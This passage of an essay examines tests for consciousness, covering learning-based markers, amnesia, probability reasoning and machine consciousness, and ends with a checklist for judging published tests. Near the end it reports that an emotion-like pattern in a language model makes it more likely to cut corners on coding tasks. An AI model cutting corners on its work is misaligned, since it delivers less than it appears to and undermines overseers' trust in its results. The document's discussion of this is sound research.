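| Following instructions by imagination | Nothing | Language; the instruction for about 30 seconds | Pass, with frequent reminders |
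| PCI | Nothing | Nothing | Pass, if the index does not depend on forming memories |

To find out whether a neural test measures experience, learning or memory, researchers could take the same neural measure in conscious people with and without impaired learning. They could test adults with hippocampal amnesia and healthy adults of the same age, using tones so faint that people hear only some of them. Participants would say immediately after some tones whether they had heard anything, and do nothing after others. In a separate session, the researchers would use clearly audible tones to test trace conditioning and second-order conditioning.

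If patients show the same brain response to the tones as healthy people, the response does not depend on the learning the patients have lost. A tester could then use this response with newborns without worrying that an immature hippocampus would block it in a baby who experienced the tone. If the response is missing even though the patients say they heard the tone, it depends on memory, and a tester could conclude little about what a newborn feels from not finding it.

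Brain damage differs between patients, so the experiment should also include healthy people with temporary amnesia from a light dose of midazolam. Researchers could compare each person's response on the drug with their response on a day without it. Midazolam also makes people drowsy, and drowsiness alone might weaken the response. A third session, with a drug that causes similar drowsiness but less forgetting, would show how much of any change was due to memory.

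This experiment would also test Birch and colleagues' prediction that, at least across mammals, signatures of experience are signatures of accessibility to UAL. If "accessible" means only that a tone reaches the mechanisms behind UAL, tones that patients and healthy people hear should produce the signature, and both groups should be able to use them immediately. Tones they miss should not produce the signature, and neither group should be able to use them immediately.

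Zacks and Jablonka offer ignition as a more specific candidate for the signature. In the workspace theory that they match to UAL, activity in one part of the brain fades quickly unless it sets off ignition, a sudden, coordinated burst of activity across many areas. If the human hub is largely in the neocortex, as they suggest, ignition should survive damage to the hippocampus. In fish, the region corresponding to the hippocampus would itself be the hub, so damage there should abolish ignition.

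In 1993 John Polich and Larry Squire recorded the P300, the family of responses that includes the P3b, in amnesic patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. The patients had to detect rare stimuli among repeated ones, and their responses were much like those of healthy people. In 1996 Robert Knight found that damage around the hippocampus weakened a related response to new and unexpected events. These late responses therefore seem to differ in how much they depend on the hippocampus, so a tester can't assume that a result for one applies to another.

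Neither study compared stimuli that people experienced with stimuli they missed. In Polich and Squire's study, the patients also had to respond to the stimuli they detected, so the signal could still reflect the response. There seem to be no published data on the global effect or the PCI in people with amnesia.

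## Deciding what a pass or a fail shows, in humans, animals and machines

A tester usually has a learning score but no brain recording that could explain it. How much the score should change her view of whether the subject is conscious depends on how often conscious subjects pass the test and how often nonconscious subjects do. People with amnesia are conscious but can fail very often. Learning in decerebrate animals suggests that nonconscious subjects sometimes pass.

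### An example with invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented. A tester starts with a probability of 0.5 that a subject is conscious (her prior). On her learning test, 60% of conscious subjects pass, and so do 10% of subjects without consciousness. Out of 200 subjects, 100 are conscious and 60 of them pass, along with 10 of the other 100. Since 60 of the 70 who pass are conscious, a pass raises the probability to 60/70, or about 0.86. The 130 who fail include 40 conscious subjects, so a fail lowers it to 40/130, or about 0.31.

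Her next subject has a damaged memory store. Among people with such damage, 10% of those who are conscious pass, and 5% of those who are not conscious pass. Out of 100 of each, 90 conscious subjects and 95 others fail, so the probability that a subject who fails is conscious is 90/185, or 0.49, barely below the 0.5 she started with. If she used the rates for healthy subjects by mistake, she would get 0.31 and might give up on a patient who is fully conscious.

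| Invented case | Conscious subjects who pass | Others who pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy subjects | 60% | 10% | 0.86 | 0.31 |
| Subjects with damaged memory | 10% | 5% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| A test that only conscious subjects pass, but few of them do | 5% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| A test that subjects can easily pass without consciousness | 60% | 50% | 0.55 | 0.44 |

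A pass is strong evidence of consciousness if subjects without consciousness pass much less often than conscious ones, even if most conscious subjects fail. Learning without awareness can therefore weaken the evidence from a pass. A fail is strong evidence against consciousness only if conscious subjects of the same kind would nearly always have passed, so amnesia mainly can weaken the evidence from a fail.

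UAL's defenders hope that their marker is like the test that only conscious subjects pass. A fail on such a test must still count slightly against consciousness. If a pass raises the probability of consciousness, a fail has to lower it, because the probabilities after a pass and after a fail, weighted by how likely each result is, must average to the prior. The drop can be too small to matter, as it is here.

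The prior probability of consciousness matters too. If a tester starts at 0.999, rather than 0.5, for a woman who is complaining of toothache, a fail at the healthy rates still leaves the probability above 0.99. For a fruit fly with a prior of 0.1, a pass at the same rates raises it only to 0.40.

She can often find out which rates to use by giving the subject a simpler task with the same stimuli and response. If a patient learns when the tone and the puff overlap, but not when a gap separates them, damaged memory is a likely explanation, and she should use the rates for people with that damage.

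### Why two fails may count as one

A second test adds a lot only if its mistakes are independent of the first test's. Suppose a subject fails both trace conditioning and reversal learning, and each test has the pass rates found in healthy subjects, 60% for those who are conscious and 10% for those who are not. If the tests were independent, 16% of conscious subjects and 81% of the others would fail both, and the probability that this subject is conscious would fall to 0.16.

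Suppose that 30% of conscious subjects have poor memories and always fail both tests, while the rest pass each test six times out of seven. Overall, 60% of conscious subjects still pass each test. But about 31% of them now fail both, so the probability that a subject is conscious falls only from 0.31 after one fail to 0.28 after two. The second fail adds very little evidence because poor memory explains both.

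Passes can overlap in the same way. If an automatic process lets the same 10% of unconscious subjects pass both tests, two passes leave the probability that a subject is conscious at about 0.84. Treating the tests as independent would give 0.97.

If the five features of UAL share mechanisms, as Birch and colleagues say, a tester should not treat them as five separate pieces of evidence. Finding all five in an animal is still stronger evidence than finding only one, because fewer simple processes could produce all five.

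In their 2024 review *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues recommend comparing tests that are unlikely to make the same errors. For a patient with amnesia, the perturbational complexity index (PCI) or a test of whether she can combine a colour and a shape at first sight would be better than a second learning test.

### Where the error rates come from

To measure real pass rates, testers need subjects whose consciousness is not in doubt. Bayne and colleagues call this the toughest challenge for any test. Testers have no independent way to find out which members of a disputed group are conscious, and if they had one, they wouldn't need the test. They therefore measure the rates in people whose state most researchers already agree on, such as awake adults who describe what they experience.

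Rates from one group may not apply to another. Following an instruction is good evidence of consciousness in a patient with a brain injury, but Bayne and colleagues think it is implausible to treat it as reliable evidence in an AI system. A learning test that works well in healthy adults may miss most conscious newborns.

They discuss three ways to justify a test. One is to show that it is a version of a test people already accept. Doctors accept that a patient who squeezes a hand on request is conscious, so they have reason to accept that a patient who imagines playing tennis on request is conscious too. This approach can't justify using the test on a new kind of subject, and it assumes that the original test is valid.

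Another approach is to derive the test from a theory of consciousness. But researchers take at least 22 theories seriously, and most describe adult humans, so it is often unclear what they imply about a bee. This approach also risks being circular, because testing a theory requires knowing which creatures are conscious, and the test was supposed to establish that.

Bayne and colleagues prefer the iterative natural kind strategy. If consciousness is a natural kind, meaning a category whose members share an underlying nature, researchers can study it as they once studied heat. People relied on their sense of hot and cold to design the first thermometers, and later used thermometers to correct that sense.

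The strategy starts with the agreed cases and works outward. Suppose four tests give the same result in healthy adults, but when researchers try them on a neighbouring group, such as sedated adults, the learning test differs from the other three. The researchers then trust the learning test less for sedated people, and somewhat less for healthy adults too. They take these revised levels of confidence to the next group and repeat the process, perhaps adding a test that only suits that group. Bayne and colleagues suggest starting with human cases, including infants and unresponsive patients, before moving on to animals and AI systems.

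When tests disagree about an individual, one recommendation is to check first whether the failed test suits that individual. If it does, researchers should ask whether the pass or the fail is more likely to be wrong, given how the tests perform in the individual's group and in neighbouring groups.

### Whether to start with humans or animals

Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, accept the strategy but think that leaving animals until after coma patients and AI systems would be a massive misstep. Researchers can give many tests to many species, at different ages, which makes it easier to see which results occur together. The paper lists tests of learning, mental simulation, dream-like states in sleep, animals' confidence in their own judgements, and decisions that weigh up feelings and other information.

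They also find the review's ratings of existing tests odd. It rates the PCI as possibly applicable to AI systems and to xenobots, small synthetic organisms made from animal cells, but not to birds. They also object that the review treats UAL as one test, because they see it as a theory that a single mechanism produces several learning abilities and is enough for experience.

Much of the dispute depends on what makes one group "close" to another. An adult octopus might be closer than a newborn baby to an adult human in age and behaviour, but the baby is far closer in ancestry. Bayne and colleagues leave the choice of measure open. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* suggests comparing what systems are made of, how their parts affect one another and how their activity unfolds over time. It adds that the right comparison depends on the theory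 or test.

Animals are better than humans for finding out which tests agree, but agreement can't show what the tests have in common. Across 50 species, those that pass tests of trace conditioning might also pass tests of reversal learning and episodic-like memory because all three need a good memory. People with amnesia are conscious, so if most of them fail a test, its agreement with other memory-dependent tests in animals is weak evidence that any of these tests detects experience. Researchers therefore need to study humans to find out what a test measures, even if they start with another group.

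Bayne and colleagues consider a more basic objection, that consciousness may have one underlying nature in humans and another in very different creatures. If so, starting from humans would favour human-like experience. They reply that there is no evidence yet of more than one underlying nature, and that research has to start from agreed cases anyway. That is a good reason to begin with humans, but tests developed this way may never detect a very different kind of experience.

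### Switching an animal's awareness of a stimulus on and off

Birch proposed a method in 2022 that needs less agreement about theories. Gottlieb (2024) explains in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* that the method rests on what Birch calls the facilitation hypothesis, which holds that a cluster of abilities is easier to use on a stimulus when it is perceived consciously than when it is perceived unconsciously. The abilities Birch suggests include trace conditioning and rapid reversal learning. He treats them like symptoms of a disease, so each adds to the evidence but none is conclusive.

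Birch calls this approach "theory-light". A theory-heavy approach would start from one theory, such as global workspace theory, and check whether an animal meets its conditions. A theory-neutral approach would look for similarities between animals and humans without assuming anything about what consciousness does.

An experimenter could train bees to respond to a visual pattern in trace conditioning, reversal learning and delay conditioning, then mask the pattern more and more strongly. If the hypothesis is right and bees are conscious, trace conditioning and reversal learning should disappear at the same level of masking, while delay conditioning survives. In people, the same two abilities should disappear when the person stops reporting the pattern. Birch and colleagues predicted in 2020 that masking would have this effect on animals with unlimited associative learning (UAL).

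This design reduces the problem of memory. Each bee has the same memory whether or not the pattern is masked, so a poor memory can't explain why it learns from the visible pattern but not the masked one. The experimenter can conclude nothing from a bee that fails in both conditions.

But a mask also makes a task harder, and learners may fail at demanding tasks first for that reason alone. A camera linked to a simple learning program would probably fail at the tasks in the same order as its picture got noisier. To rule this out, the experimenter could make delay conditioning as difficult as trace conditioning, for instance by using patterns that are harder to tell apart, and check whether masking still affects the two differently. A response that changed direction when the pattern became invisible would be stronger evidence, because difficulty would not explain it. Bayne and colleagues cite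 a 2021 study that tested whether rhesus monkeys respond differently to visible and subliminal stimuli.

The evidence from humans is also unsettled. Some studies have found reversal learning, or learning across a time gap, with stimuli that people or monkeys apparently did not see. Until researchers know which abilities people lose when they are unaware of a stimulus, they can't be sure what pattern to look for in bees.

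### Gottlieb's objection

Gottlieb argues that a marker can depend on a theory without mentioning one. An ability is theory-light in a useful sense only if it counts as evidence of consciousness on most of the theories researchers hold. He thinks trace conditioning counts as evidence on only a few.

Distraction disrupts trace conditioning, which suggests that an animal has to attend to the signal. It also has to keep the signal in working memory, which Gottlieb treats as having it in a global workspace. So he first simplifies the question by asking which theories would accept a stimulus's presence in the workspace as evidence that the animal experiences it.

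Gottlieb also sets a high standard for evidence, requiring both a high probability of experience and a probable explanatory connection between the workspace and experience. The second requirement excludes cases like that of a man who takes his wife's contraceptive pills. He is very unlikely to become pregnant, but his taking them is no evidence for that, since the pills have nothing to do with it.

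| Theory | What it links to consciousness | Does presence in the workspace count, according to Gottlieb? |
|---|---|---|
| Global workspace theory | Entry into the workspace | Yes |
| Jesse Prinz's attention theory | Attention to a mid-level perception | Yes, but it is close to being the same theory |
| Hakwan Lau's reality monitoring theory | A mechanism that evaluates perceptions and passes them on to thought | Plausibly |
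| Recurrent processing theory | Feedback within sensory areas | No |
| Most higher-order theories | Awareness of one's own mental state | No |
| Integrated information theory | How far a system's causal structure forms a unified whole | Doubtful |
| Attention schema theory | The brain's model of its own attention | No, since it explains why we claim to be conscious |
| Merker's midbrain theory | Integration in the midbrain | No |

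A 2022 study reported that fruit flies can learn across gaps of up to 20 seconds. Even if this learning requires a workspace, most higher-order theories would probably still imply that flies are not conscious, because there is no evidence that insects can represent themselves in the way these theories require.

One reply is that two things can be connected without either explaining the other. A falling barometer is evidence of a storm because a drop in air pressure causes both. On the UAL theory, a single architecture likewise produces both learning and experience. Gottlieb doubts that such an indirect link would work, partly because consciousness might have different physical bases in different creatures. But UAL's defenders describe the architecture by what its units do, so it too could have different physical bases. The reply still won't persuade higher-order theorists, who deny that this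 architecture is enough for experience.

Another reply is that Gottlieb tests only part of the original argument, which relied on all eight hallmarks together. A supporter of recurrent processing theory, who thinks feedback rather than the workspace explains experience, could still agree that any animal with all eight hallmarks has that feedback. Gottlieb also extends his conclusion from trace conditioning to the rest of UAL by assuming that UAL's features form a cluster, but the evidence from brain damage supports only a weak version of that assumption.

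A tester can also divide her confidence between theories. Suppose she gives 40% to theories on which a pass raises the probability of consciousness from 0.5 to 0.86, and 60% to theories on which a pass leaves it at 0.5. If a pass is equally likely under both groups of theories, it should raise her overall probability to about 0.64. Gottlieb replies to such proposals that the result now depends on how much she trusts each theory, so the method is no longer theory-light. He is right about that, but the pass still raises her probability of consciousness.

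Gottlieb accepts that his objection may not matter much if the aim is to avoid a moral disaster, such as farming vast numbers of insects that can suffer. Evidence that counts under only two theories might be enough to justify caution, though not to settle which animals are conscious.

*Consciousness at sea* argues that, without a theory of consciousness, there is little reason to think unlimited associative learning is a reliable marker. Masking experiments on people who can report what they see could provide a reason that doesn't depend on choosing a theory. They therefore matter more to the case for animal consciousness than any further demonstration that bees can learn.

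### Why an animal's failure does not show absence

Birch and colleagues conjecture that sea slugs, segmented worms and nematodes lack UAL, but they call this very tentative. Pond snails have shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes, but Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had properly tested such animals on compound stimuli. Even in rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish, experimenters had studied the features of UAL separately. For many species, "lacks UAL" therefore means that nobody has tested for it thoroughly enough.

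A fail on a well-designed test would still be hard to interpret, because nobody knows how often conscious snails would pass. If only 1% of conscious snails passed, a fail would be almost no evidence that a snail lacked consciousness. More generally, Bayne and colleagues point out that a test with low or unknown sensitivity can't support a claim that consciousness is absent.

Consciousness may also come in simpler forms than the test can detect. de Weerd and Dung (2025), in *How to Live in the Moment*, acknowledge that theories based on humans may focus on features that consciousness does not need. They still think researchers should rely mainly on humans and other living animals rather than on reconstructions of evolution. They argue that if a theory implies a date for the origin of consciousness, that date can't confirm the theory unless there is independent evidence for that date. This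 applies to UAL. Birch and colleagues date its origin to the Cambrian period, over 500 million years ago, but this does not make UAL a better marker.

Failing a test would show that a subject isn't conscious only if consciousness required the ability it lacks, and theories disagree about what consciousness requires. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* gives the example of pain in fish. Fish have no cortex, so they can't feel pain if consciousness requires loops between the thalamus and the cortex, but they might if feedback within sensory areas is enough.

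Some researchers would also start from a higher prior. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* recommends assuming that many animals are conscious, not only those with human-like minds. With a prior of 0.9 and the healthy rates from the invented example, the probability of consciousness would still be 0.80 after a fail.

### Testing the restriction to evolved organisms

Birch and colleagues accept that people might one day build a machine with open-ended learning and few, if any, of the hallmarks. They call such learning derived, like heredity in viruses. They limit their claim that the hallmarks are sufficient for consciousness to living organisms. A machine that passed a UAL test would therefore not refute their theory, and the theory would not imply that the machine was conscious.

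"Derived" describes where the machine's learning came from, which need not affect how it works now. If engineers built an exact copy of a rat, its learning would be derived, but its perception, memory, value and action would be connected as they are in the original. It would be strange to conclude that only the original could feel pain. The line between evolved and designed is also blurred. People have bred dogs to be easy to train, researchers assemble xenobots from living cells, and programmers can let learning systems evolve in a simulation.

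The distinction is still useful to testers because a designed system may have this kind of learning without the organisation that accompanies it in animals. Testers therefore have to look for that organisation directly.

The restriction to living organisms is easier to defend as a claim about the limits of the evidence. Everything that researchers agree is conscious is alive, so nobody knows whether the same organisation would produce experience in something that isn't. But Birch and colleagues give no argument that being alive is necessary, so their theory leaves open whether a machine with all eight hallmarks would be conscious.

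### Why a machine's learning is weaker evidence

*Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* (2025) points out that we can reasonably trust what other people say about their experiences because humans have similar physical architectures. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) says that extending findings from one species to another is relatively manageable when their brain structures match, as in many mammals, and gets much harder as their organisation differs.

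*A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) discusses what Browning and Veit call the extrapolation problem, which is that researchers need further assumptions to apply a sign validated in humans to anything else. In animals, structural, functional and evolutionary similarity to humans supports those assumptions. Machines have none of these similarities, and there is no group of machines whose consciousness is already known.

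Engineers often build machines specifically to learn well, so the false-positive rate in the invented example could be much higher for machines than the 10% that might apply to animals. If 95% of conscious machines and 90% of unconscious ones would pass a learning test, a pass raises the probability of consciousness only from 0.50 to 0.51. Nobody knows the real figures, which is a reason not to use the animal figure for machines.

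Another problem is that language models learn from text written by conscious people, so they can reproduce signs of consciousness whether or not they are conscious, just as a recorder can play back a groan without being in pain. If asked about a woman who was ill after eating supermarket prawns, a model might correctly predict that she would avoid a restaurant known for its prawns. That would show that the model had learned how people behave, not that anything had lost its value for the model itself. Tests based on what a system says about itself have the same problem. The AI consciousness test, which looks for spontaneous use of ideas about inner experience, avoids it by "boxing" the system, which means keeping it from learning those ideas from people.

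In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) discuss patterns of activity that other researchers found in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model made by Anthropic. The patterns correspond to emotions such as desperation and affect what the model does. The one for desperation makes it more likely to cut corners. Chandaria and colleagues, several of whom work at Google DeepMind, interpret the patterns as representations of emotions that the model took from human writing. The model loses nothing if it fails a coding test, whereas an animal that runs out of food may die.

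Whether this difference matters depends on what consciousness requires. Chandaria and colleagues describe systems at five levels: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the self-maintaining organism, and the organism together with its environment. A learning score is evidence about behaviour, while the UAL architecture is mostly a claim about computation. Someone who thinks the right computation is enough for consciousness may already regard the emotion patterns as relevant, but someone who thinks experience requires an organism whose survival is at stake will not.

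Chandaria and colleagues built a probability model that combines a person's confidence in each level with the evidence about it. The model gave more weight to evidence of detailed internal organisation than to surface behaviour. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions. They stress that this range shows how sensitive the result is to those assumptions and is not a measurement of how likely consciousness is.

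Looking inside the machine is therefore better than relying on its learning, but it also has weaknesses. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) says the leading approach is to search machines for mechanisms that researchers have linked to human consciousness. This assumes that running the right computations is enough for consciousness, which many researchers dispute. *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness* warns that behavioural tests may count unconscious machines as conscious, while tests of architecture may miss forms of consciousness unlike ours.

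Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024), in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, think that wrongly denying an animal moral consideration is often far worse than wrongly granting it. With AI systems, they think either error could cause grave harm, so it is harder to err on the side of caution. They suggest adapting the markers used for animals into a probabilistic method for assessing AI systems. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026), in *Just aware enough*, propose the more modest aim of measuring how well a system selects, stores and uses information, without drawing any conclusion about consciousness. A learning test suits that aim well, because the tester then wants to know about learning performance itself.

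### A checklist for judging a published test

1. Does the test concern whether the subject can ever be conscious, is conscious now, or experiences a particular stimulus?
2. Do the researchers treat only a pass as evidence, or a fail as well? If they rely on fails, how often do conscious subjects of this kind pass?
3. Who provided the error rates, and how did the researchers know whether those people were conscious?
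4. Could the subject hear, see or feel the stimuli, make the response and remember for long enough? Did it succeed at a simpler task that needed the same abilities?
5. Was there a control condition, and how often would a subject meet the criterion by chance?
6. If the study claims learning without awareness, did the researchers measure awareness during learning, and awareness of what?
7. If the subject took several tests, could one problem, such as poor memory, explain all the fails? Could one automatic process explain all the passes?
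8. Is there independent evidence that the subject has the organisation that supposedly links this learning to experience?
9. Could the subject have passed because someone designed it to, or because it learned from human behaviour?
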